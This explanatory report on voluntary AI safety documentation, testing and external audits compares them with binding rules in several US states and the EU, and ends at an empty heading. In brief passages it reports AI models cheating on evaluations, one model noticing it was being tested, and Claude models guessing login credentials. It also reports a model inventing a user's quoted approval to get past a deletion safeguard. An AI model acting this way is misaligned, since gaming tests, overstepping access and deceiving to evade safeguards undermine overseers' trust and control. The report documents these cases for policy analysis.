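# Voluntary documentation, testing and external audits at leading AI companies, and what they show about mandatory standards

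## What AI companies do voluntarily, and the two claims built on it

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, train AI models at or near the limit of current ability. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as frontier if it performs no more than a year behind the state of the art. These companies publish long documents about the dangers of their products, test their models for abilities that could help someone make a weapon, and let outsiders check some of the work. Much of this goes beyond what any law requires. Some people take it as proof that legislators could require it of every developer, while others think it mostly helps the companies avoid legislation.

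### Documentation, testing and audit

Documentation mostly means the system card (some companies say "model card"), which a developer publishes with a model to describe its abilities, tests, risks and safeguards. A typical one is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. Anthropic judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new kind. It also raises its estimate of the risk of catastrophe from misalignment (a model acting on aims its makers did not intend) from "very low" to "low", a disclosure that does not help its marketing.

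Two other kinds of document, safety frameworks and risk reports, support the card. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangerous abilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework. A risk report is a developer's written argument, with evidence, about how much danger its models pose at a given date.

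Companies test their own models and also invite outside organisations to test them, which is called external evaluation. In one such evaluation, METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what frontier models can do, gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a set of software tasks and estimated the length of task the model could finish half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the model's attempts to cheat as failures, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not consider either number a robust measurement.

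Weak elicitation and evaluation awareness both make testing hard. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. When it is weak, the model scores low and is easy to mistake for a safe one. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that someone is testing it, which may change how it behaves. METR noticed GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment while it worked.

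In an external audit, an outsider uses non-public information to check a company's safety claims and practices against a standard. For its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR read five passages missing from the public version, saw a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. Whether that counts as an audit depends on how strictly one defines "standard". Brundage and colleagues insist that auditors need meaningful standards to audit against, and they call the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors "nascent". AI auditors do not yet have much like the detailed rules, written by others, that accountants use to check a company's books.

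Brundage and colleagues also propose AI Assurance Levels (AALs), a four-step scale for how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. The scale runs from AAL-1, where the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, to AAL-4, where the auditor can rule out any significant deception by the company. They describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice in AI and think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

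An embedded evaluator, which OpenAI calls an "embedded assessor", is an outside assessor who works inside a company with access to internal systems and staff. The term is new, and its meaning is still changing. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* both announced this arrangement in the autumn of 2026.

### Who takes part

Developers choose which outside assessors to invite and what to show them, and sometimes control what they may publish. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces contract terms that require assessors to get the company's written approval before publishing. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors, though some decline, and says payment never depends on the result.

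There are few outside evaluators. When the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked OpenAI who had tested its models before release, the company named METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs, and the American and British government institutes. Apollo Research specialises in models that work against their developers, and its stated goal in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) is to find out whether OpenAI's models try to subvert the methods meant to align or control them. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which tests for biological risk, and with the consultancy Accenture. METR works with both companies, so its independence and staffing matter a good deal to anyone who relies on these evaluations.

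The government institutes are the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI lists them among the outside experts it collaborates with. Testing by a state body is still voluntary when it is done by agreement with the developer.

Legislators can make these voluntary practices mandatory, and they or their staff read the evaluators' reports. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes how a METR report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own model development alarmed people in the field, some of whom are now calling for new regulation.

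### Where the practices came from

Model cards are the oldest of these practices. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, presented at a conference in January 2019, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that anyone releasing a machine-learning model attach a one- or two-page record of what the model is for, what it is not for, and how well it works for different groups of people. Their worked examples were a smile detector and a filter for toxic comments, and they were concerned about failures such as face recognition that made more errors on darker-skinned women. They added that a card should not oblige a company to reveal proprietary training techniques, and Anthropic still cites commercial sensitivity as a reason for keeping training information private. Outside testing of frontier models came next. OpenAI says it began giving independent evaluators early versions of models with the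 launch of GPT-4 in 2023. The first safety frameworks appeared later that year, Anthropic's in September and OpenAI's in December. Companies then used system cards to report results under these frameworks, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o and o1-preview. The cards have grown a great deal since. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on Anthropic's November card, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses sections on biological threats, cyberattacks, influence campaigns, the hijacking of AI agents by hidden instructions, and METR's findings, and he says he covers only what is new.

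### Self-regulation and its neighbours

When no law requires them, all these practices are self-regulation, meaning rules and checks that companies set for themselves, alone or together.

A firm can announce a rule on its own. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, published in September 2026, sets out which cases of misbehaviour by its models the company will disclose. OpenAI also released six initial reports. This information is useful, but OpenAI wrote the rule, applies it to itself, and can change it at any time.

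An industry body can judge a company more independently than the company can judge itself. American advertising has had such a body, the National Advertising Division, since 1971, according to BBB National Programs' *The Green Claims Effect*. It rules on whether advertisers' claims are truthful. Joint pledges, such as the White House commitments of 2023 and the White House Accord of 2026, are looser. Several companies promise the same thing, but a shared promise does not by itself create anyone to hear complaints. BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) raises the same concern about a June 2026 executive order that lets developers show models to the US government before release. It argues that such review lets the two sides exchange information, while accountability usually takes standards, transparency and independent evaluation. BBB National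 Programs runs self-regulation schemes and so has an interest in recommending them, but the distinction is a good one.

Industry can also write rules that the state enforces, an arrangement often called co-regulation. Sridhar, who directs privacy work at BBB National Programs, recommends applying lessons from the safe harbour scheme in American children's privacy law to AI. Under that scheme, industry groups draft the rules and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) approves them. Brundage and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for AI audits, with an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of American listed companies. The new body would be a nonprofit that could revoke a bad auditor's accreditation, and the government would have the final say on its standards.

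Even a single company's promise can have some legal force. BBB National Programs (2023) pointed out that that year's White House commitments were representations in commerce, so the FTC could pursue a company that broke them under the laws against unfair and deceptive acts. But the FTC cannot use those laws to force a company to make such commitments.

Under direct regulation, the state writes and enforces the rules, whether or not companies agree. For example, on June 12, 2026, the US government took export control action over the cybersecurity implications of Anthropic's latest models.

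### The two claims

The feasibility claim is that because some companies already follow a practice, all could be required to. Spelled out, it runs:

1. Some frontier developers already follow the practice, at a cost they can bear.
2. The other frontier developers are enough like them to follow it too.
3. The practice would keep most of its value if companies did it under orders.
4. So legislators could require it of every frontier developer.

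The first premise is usually easy to support. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text of the models' reasoning before they answer, and non-public information about how each company monitors its own use of AI. No company had the right to approve the final report. It is therefore hard to argue that this kind of outside review can't be done.

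The second premise is weaker, because four very large companies don't represent every developer. Even Brundage and colleagues, who want far more auditing than exists today, recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI generally and AAL-2 only for the companies closest to the state of the art. Audit costs rise with each level. On the third premise, a company that volunteers for an assessment wants it to go well and will tend to answer questions, while one that is legally required to take part may answer through its lawyers.

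The substitution claim is that voluntary practice delays, weakens or takes the place of binding rules. Its usual reasoning is:

1. Legislators write binding rules when enough people think nobody has a danger in hand.
2. Voluntary practice persuades some of those people that the companies have it in hand.
3. So binding rules arrive later, come out weaker, or never arrive.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not independent enough, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke, so presenting it as a real check "looks like an attempt to evade oversight". These three criticisms, if correct, would show that the check is weak, but not that it has stopped or softened any law. That would require evidence about legislators, such as a bill that stalled after witnesses pointed to a company's programme.

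There is some evidence for the second premise. BBB National Programs greeted the 2023 White House commitments as a sign that self-regulation was "a viable solution" for AI within weeks of their signing, before anyone could know whether the companies would keep them. Standards can also become weaker without anyone opposing a law. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers recommendations that the company hopes will inform "emerging standards". The recommendations may be excellent, but a standards writer who starts from a developer's draft should expect it to leave out whatever the developer would find most awkward.

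The feasibility claim and the substitution claim can both be true of the same practice, as the Frontier Risk Report shows. Four competitors took part, which suggests that a law could require such an assessment. But any of them could have left silently before approving the use of its non-public information, and METR acknowledges that it sometimes held back an unflattering claim when it was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the assessment. METR also warns that the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability". A busy legislator who sees only the headline could easily conclude that the problem is already being handled and see less need for a law, which is the concern behind the substitution claim.

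The case for legislation is strongest when both claims are true, because then a workable rule exists and the voluntary version is delaying it. If the practice is feasible for every company but isn't delaying any law, legislators can let companies develop it further before writing it into law. If it isn't feasible for every company, a law requiring it of all of them would have been a bad law, and delaying it does less harm than critics suppose.

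Voluntary practice can also have the opposite effect and create demand for rules. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the report behind the recent calls for regulation, was itself voluntary. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public therefore received a warning without most of the reasons for it, and the warning was enough to start people asking for a law.

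### An order for judging them

If a law already requires a practice, a company's adherence to it is little evidence of what companies do voluntarily. Outsiders can't always tell which practices are required. Anthropic's September system card, for example, cites both the company's own Responsible Scaling Policy and a Frontier Compliance Framework, and the word "compliance" suggests that part of the card was written to meet a legal requirement.

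The next consideration is the quality of each practice, since there is no point in requiring every developer to copy one that has no substance. The one after that is the companies' record. A legislator needs to know which version of a practice they have actually sustained, because nobody may ever have carried out the version they promised. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 to give evaluators "employee-like access", but the researchers who spoke to NPR in November thought the programme fell far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that it missed the pledge but welcomed it because no one had forced OpenAI to do anything.

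The two claims are worth testing only then, and they need separate tests. The feasibility claim depends on costs and skills at the developers that have not volunteered, and the leading companies' documents contain very little information about these. The substitution claim depends on what legislators did, when they did it, and what they would have done otherwise.

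## Finding what the law already requires

A practice is voluntary only where no rule requires it, and the rules have changed considerably since 2025. No American law required a safety framework when Anthropic published its first one in 2023. California has required them since January 2026, and legal requirements now differ by jurisdiction.

### California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the country's first frontier AI safety law, effective January 1, 2026. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers two sizes of company. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. A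 "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, how far outside evaluators were involved, and any other steps they took to follow their framework. A system card that contains all this information counts as the report.

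"Catastrophic risk" here means only a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escape the control of its developer or user.

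Large developers must also publish a safety framework, follow it, review it every year, and justify any material change within 30 days. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including the use of third parties to assess risk. Because the law requires only a description on this topic, a developer that uses no outside evaluators could apparently comply by saying so.

Developers must also report to the state, and California's public records law doesn't cover these reports. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

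Only the Attorney General can sue, and the penalty is capped at $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so it sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that breaks the law by skipping its transparency report.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, which its editors last checked in October 2026, gives January 1, 2027 as the start date. The amended text in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's law on thresholds, transparency reports and outside evaluators, but it is stricter in places. The framework must describe "in detail" how the company handles each topic. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, and repeat violations can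 cost a large developer $3 million each. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs. That office can write rules and consider further reporting requirements, so developers' duties may grow without another vote by the legislature.

Neither California nor New York requires an audit, but Illinois will. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first state law to make large frontier developers hire an independent auditor every year. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) traces many of the Act's other duties to California and New York. Other parts of the technology industry already have audit mandates,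 and the law firm Cooley (2026) compares the Illinois rule with those in the EU's Digital Services Act and South Carolina's Age-Appropriate Code Design law. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), disclosure statements and whistleblower protections start on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later.

Under the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can pay the auditor but can't tie the fee to the result. The developer must give the auditor all the material reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but may insist on review at its offices and restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports on whether the developer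 has "substantially complied", describes any material deviations and assesses internal controls. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. A developer that fails to have the audit done can face a penalty of $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

The auditor checks compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, but the bill doesn't require the auditor to decide whether the model is safe enough to release. A bill in the New York State Senate would add a similar yearly check in that state.

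### The European Union

The EU AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with "systemic risk". As adopted in 2024, its Article 51 presumed such risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That is a tenth of California's threshold, and the Act sets no minimum revenue, so it can cover companies that SB 53 does not. Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure.

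The details are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, correctly describes the Code as voluntary, but the duties behind it are binding, and a company that doesn't sign has to show compliance some other way. The chapter's objectives also state that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission keeps a public list of signatories, which is the first thing to check for any given company.

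Signatories must make most of their disclosures to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. They must give it their unredacted framework within five business days of confirming it. They must also submit a Model Report, the Code's nearest equivalent to a system card, by the time the model goes on the market. A company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim one first and the AI Office thinks it is acting in good faith. Signatories have to publish only summaries, and only where these are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk.

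The Code is much tougher than California on outside evaluation. Qualified independent evaluators must test the model in addition to the company's own testers, with two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. Its benchmark scores can be no more than negligibly higher, and there must be no known difference that would materially raise the risk.
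2. The company searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone suitable. It then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A new flagship model will rarely meet the first exception, since companies release flagships because they score higher. The second could matter more because there are so few evaluators. When evaluators take part, they should get adequate time (the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests) and, as appropriate, access to the model's chain of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) already assessed eight developers, three of them Chinese, against these provisions.

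Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the AI Office can demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, order corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, far more than California's maximum. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes the powers as an escalating sequence that starts with requests for information, so large fines are unlikely to come first.

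The EU's AI Office is already enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI models. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) explains that recent amendments, known as the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Those postponed rules concern uses of AI.

### The federal government

No federal statute requires system cards, safety frameworks or audits. The June 2026 executive order set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and a framework for developers to show frontier models to the government before release. Just Security, a law and policy journal, notes that the order calls both "voluntary" and argues that the president could not lawfully have imposed licensing without a statute to support it. *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, reports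 that the review period was 90 days in a leaked draft and 30 days in the signed order.

The government had stronger tools, and it used one before the framework was running. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, called this a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5. Anthropic withdrew both models and restored them on July 1. After imposing the controls, the administration pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to PYMNTS, a business news site. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on June 26 that the first users would be government-vetted entities.

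In October, Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* argued that all this amounts to licensing in practice. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) agrees, and adds that the administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it. The argument is persuasive about the effect on companies, because a developer that has seen a competitor lose its best products for nearly three weeks will not treat a request for early access as optional. But a licence normally comes with published conditions and a way to appeal, and outsiders can find neither here. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, told Politico the system was "opaque, almost vibes-based".

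The early access that AI companies have given the US government since June 2026 belongs in a separate category because it is formally voluntary but given under pressure. The episode did not change the status of public documentation or audits.

### Sorting the practices

The table applies to large developers. "Disclose if done" means the practice is optional, but a company that does it must report it.

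| Practice | California (in force) | New York (from January 2027) | Illinois (from 2027 or 2028) | EU, Code signatories (in force) | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Required, public | Required, public | Required, public | Required; public summary if necessary | Voluntary |
| System card | Required, public | Required, public | Required, public | Required; public summary if necessary | Voluntary |
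| Tests for dangerous abilities | Disclose if done | Disclose if done | Disclose if done | Required | Voluntary |
| External evaluation | Disclose if done | Disclose if done | Disclose if done | Required, two exceptions | Voluntary |
| External audit | Voluntary | Voluntary | Required | Encouraged | Voluntary |
| Reporting serious incidents to the authorities | Required | Required | Required | Required | Voluntary |
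| Detail beyond the listed items | Encouraged | Voluntary | Encouraged | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Government access to models | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary | Required on request | Voluntary on paper |

Some cells in the table are simplified. In the three states, a developer must run any test it commits to in its framework, because breaking its own framework is a violation. The Code mentions external assurance only "as appropriate", which is weaker than the kind of audit Illinois intends.

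### Marking up a system card

Mowshowitz's commentary covers Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, published in November 2026. California's law was in force at the time, but the laws of New York and Illinois were not. The model was presumably trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

The section on biological threats is the easiest to classify. California's list of risks includes expert-level help with a biological weapon, so Anthropic had to summarise its assessment and the result. Only part of the section on cyberattacks is required. California's definition covers attacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, which largely excludes tests of how much the model helps a human hacker. The EU Code covers those tests because it lists "cyber offence" as a systemic risk, whoever directs the attack.

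Influence campaigns are not on California's list. The Code covers them as "harmful manipulation", but requires only an analysis for the AI Office and, at most, a high-level public summary. Neither list explicitly includes the hijacking of AI agents by hidden instructions, so the section on it is probably the most voluntary of the group. California required Anthropic to disclose the extent of outside evaluators' involvement. Anthropic also reported what METR found, which California did not require unless Anthropic counted METR's work among its own assessments.

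The September card's raised estimate of misalignment risk is a harder case. California law may have required this apparent candour, because escaping human control is also on the state's list. If Anthropic made that assessment under its framework, it had to summarise the result, and a misleading statement about catastrophic risk would itself have been a violation. Anthropic still deserves some credit for looking hard enough to find bad news, but not much for publishing the result.

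The law required many of the topics in both cards but little of the detail. SB 53 requires summaries, which a company could probably provide in a few pages. Most of the length of a modern system card is therefore still voluntary, though California "encourages" it.

### Two common errors

The first error is to count legal compliance as voluntary. California law has required large developers to publish a safety framework since January 2026, so a large developer that publishes one now is complying with the law. A company that published one in 2023 or 2024 did so voluntarily and can fairly claim credit for acting early. One that published its first in December 2025 was probably preparing for the deadline, and the same suspicion should apply to any company that hires an auditor late in 2027.

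The second error, mistaking a duty to publish a policy for a duty to reach some level of safety, is more serious because it leads people to think a safety standard exists where there is none. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, SB 53 "does not prescribe any particular standards" for the disclosures. A developer could comply in full by setting a very high threshold for danger, promising modest safeguards above it and keeping those promises. If the promises became inconvenient, it could rewrite them without anyone's approval and publish its reasons within 30 days.

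Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) credits the law with binding companies to their own commitments, but objects that it has no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The Illinois audit should help verify compliance, but it doesn't address weak commitments. It may even encourage them, since a company that faces a penalty for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less.

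The EU comes closer to a real safety requirement. Signatories must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable and, if they are not, add safeguards and assess the model again. Even there, each company writes and justifies its own criteria for what is acceptable, but the AI Office sees them unredacted and can order the company to do more.

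## Judging a company's model documentation

The law leaves most of a system card's contents to the developer, and cards range from a few pages to more than 200. Length is a poor guide to quality, so a reader needs to know what a full set of documents contains and what to check in it.

### What the fullest documents contain

Anthropic's September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is among the longest. It is still a good example, although *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor on November 9. The September card has 31 pages on catastrophic risks, 14 on cybersecurity, 49 on alignment, 27 on the model's welfare and 40 on general capabilities. Training data and methods take up less than one page, so a reader learns far more about how the model behaves than about how Anthropic made it.

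The biology chapter is typical in combining expert ratings, automated tests and the company's own judgment. Experts used a version of the model without its usual safeguards to plan a catastrophic attack, then rated its help from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (the rare insights of a world-leading expert). The biologists' median rating was 2, and one chemist gave it 0. In automated tests, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On a task in designing RNA sequences, it matched the best of 57 human participants. Anthropic has no formula for turning these scores into a verdict. It judged that the model was still below its higher threshold, the one for new kinds of weapon, because the model seldom had original ideas, had poor strategic judgment and made mistakes that only an expert would catch.

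In the alignment chapter, Anthropic also reports that around half of its training environments for computer use either rewarded cheating or left room for it. It removed those environments from future training runs. The chapter also reports that when Anthropic gave its models a login screen and no password, every production Claude model tried to guess the credentials in every run.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra opens with its worst news, that this is the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability under its Preparedness Framework. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Google DeepMind arranges its longest document, the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by type of risk. The section on chemical, biological,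 radiological and nuclear weapons starts with threat modelling (who might misuse the model, and how), then compares the model with the company's danger levels, and has separate parts on outside testing and on whether the model underperformed deliberately. This order is sensible because a test score means little until the reader knows which threat it relates to.

A system card covers one model, while Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covers all its models as of July 15, including two that it does not plan to release and that may therefore never get a system card. The card for a new model mostly describes what has changed since the last risk report, so readers cannot judge Anthropic's reasoning from the card alone.

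A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough, with a main claim, supporting claims and evidence for each. Nuclear and offshore oil operators have long written them. Anthropic's argument about misalignment has roughly this form. It rests on numbered claims, including that Anthropic's models "are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities" and that the expected harm from known misalignment is low. Critics can therefore challenge one claim at a time, and in each new system card Anthropic reviews the claims and explains whether the new model weakens any of them.

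Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses safety cases. An internal body must approve a written safety case before Google deploys a model broadly, according to *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework*, a summary by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks company policies. This may well improve Google's decisions, but outsiders can check the safety case only if Google publishes it.

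### Eight questions to ask

A reader with an afternoon and a 200-page card should not start on page one. These questions find most of what matters:

1. Is the version the company tested the one it released? Testing a model without safeguards shows what someone who defeats them could get. Testing the finished product shows what ordinary users get. The company should make clear which version produced each result.
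2. Did the company fix the danger threshold before it saw the result? The best evidence is an older, dated document with the threshold in it.
3. Could another team repeat the test? It would need the task, the tools, the time limit, the number of attempts and the scoring rules.
4. Does the company report failures, including its own? Every large training project has some, so a card without any is suspicious.
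5. Does the document cover internal use? Staff often use a model before the public does, and sometimes with fewer restrictions.
6. Do the results support the conclusion? It helps to write the inference out in one sentence and look for the missing step.
7. Does the company mark what it has left out?
8. Does it date the document and disclose corrections?

The table applies them to Anthropic's September card and to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), from February. "Yes" counts as one point and "partly" as half. Google's card deliberately gives little detail. It is meant to provide "essential information", and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page says that full results belong in safety reports, with summaries in the model cards.

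| Question | Anthropic's card | Google's card |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Released version tested? | Partly: an earlier version for the expert exercises | Partly: tests focused on the slower Deep Think mode |
| 2. Threshold fixed first? | Partly: numbers for single tests, judgment overall | Partly: danger levels come from an earlier framework |
| 3. Repeatable? | Partly: good detail, but many tasks are private | No: summaries only |
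| 4. Failures reported? | Yes | Partly: known limitations, in brief |
| 5. Internal use covered? | Yes | No |
| 6. Conclusion supported? | Partly: clearer on misalignment than on biology | Partly: short reasons for each risk |
| 7. Omissions marked? | Yes | Partly: fuller results belong elsewhere |
| 8. Dated and corrected? | Yes: exact date, and fixes an error in earlier cards | Partly: month only, with a warning that the card may change |
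| Total out of 8 | 6 | 3 |

Google's low score shows how little someone can check from the short card alone, not that Google tests badly. The company's October report on Gemini 4 Argon has sections on elicitation, outside testing and evaluation awareness, and would probably score much higher.

Anthropic lost points for an inconsistency in its chapter on catastrophic risk. Near the start, it states that all the chapter's evaluations used the final version of Mythos 5.1. Two pages later, it explains that the expert exercises generally used an earlier version with the safeguards removed. Anthropic suspects that this earlier version had worse judgment and fewer ideas than the final one, and those same weaknesses persuaded it that the model was below its higher biology threshold. It saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but admits that the difference between versions modestly reduces its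 confidence. The conclusion may still be right, but the evidence for it is weaker than Anthropic's first statement suggests.

Question 2 is also a problem for Anthropic's newer card. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 belongs below the same biology threshold, but asks "what kind of higher number would have triggered" it. If no possible score could have changed the company's decision, the scores do little to justify it. Mowshowitz describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes", though he thinks the decisions are usually good.

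Anthropic's card is strong on internal use because it gives details that readers could not get from a percentage alone. Anthropic's monitoring found that Fable 5.1 worked around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions checked. In one case, a safeguard required the user's explicit approval before a deletion, and the model made up a quotation from the user giving that approval.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

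Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models and its partners score the whole industry this way. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* rates companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point for adequate disclosure. The indicators cover how a company builds a model, what the model is like and how people use it. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* groups the indicators into 15 areas, including data acquisition, model access and monitoring after release.

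The latest edition, from December 2025, scored 13 companies on one flagship model each. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) shows that seven companies submitted their own reports and the Index team wrote the other six.

| Company | Model | Score | Who prepared the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Granite 3.3 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | Palmyra X5 | 72 | Company |
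| AI21 Labs | Jamba-1.6 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 | 46 | Index team |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | Nova Premier | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | o3 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | 32 | Index team |
| Meta | Llama 4 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | 26 | Index team |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | 18 | Index team |
| Midjourney | Midjourney V7 | 14 | Index team |
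| xAI | Grok 3 | 14 | Index team |

The mean is 40.7, which the Index's own site gives as 41 and Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) gives as 40. It was 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Some of the latest fall occurred because the researchers replaced some indicators and made others harder to satisfy. Changes in the companies' relative positions are better evidence, since all the companies faced the same new indicators. Among the six companies in every edition, Meta has fallen from first in 2023 to last, OpenAI has fallen from second to fifth, and AI21 Labs has risen from fifth to first.

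The five large developers that belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, all scored in the middle. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) suggests that such companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. The scores are consistent with that motive but don't prove it. The seven companies that submitted reports averaged 54, while the other six averaged 25. Perhaps open companies are more willing to take part, or perhaps filling in the form leads companies to disclose more. A company's low score may partly reflect that it didn't submit a report.

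The Index measures how much a company discloses, and a legislator worried about catastrophe should use it for little else. IBM earned an impressive 95 for Granite 3.3, which is not a frontier model, and few people fear that it will help anyone build a weapon. The Index counts a disclosure about the data supply as much as one about dangerous capabilities, and a company can earn a point by clearly describing a poor test.

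Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) made a narrower comparison of how companies reported tests for dangerous abilities. On biology and chemistry, it credited Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus with a "high level of detail" and more than ten evaluations, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with a moderate level, and DeepSeek's R1 with none. By contrast, DeepSeek is only three points behind OpenAI on the Stanford index. Even the narrower comparison measures reporting, and a thorough report can still reach the wrong conclusion.

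### Late, missing and shortened cards

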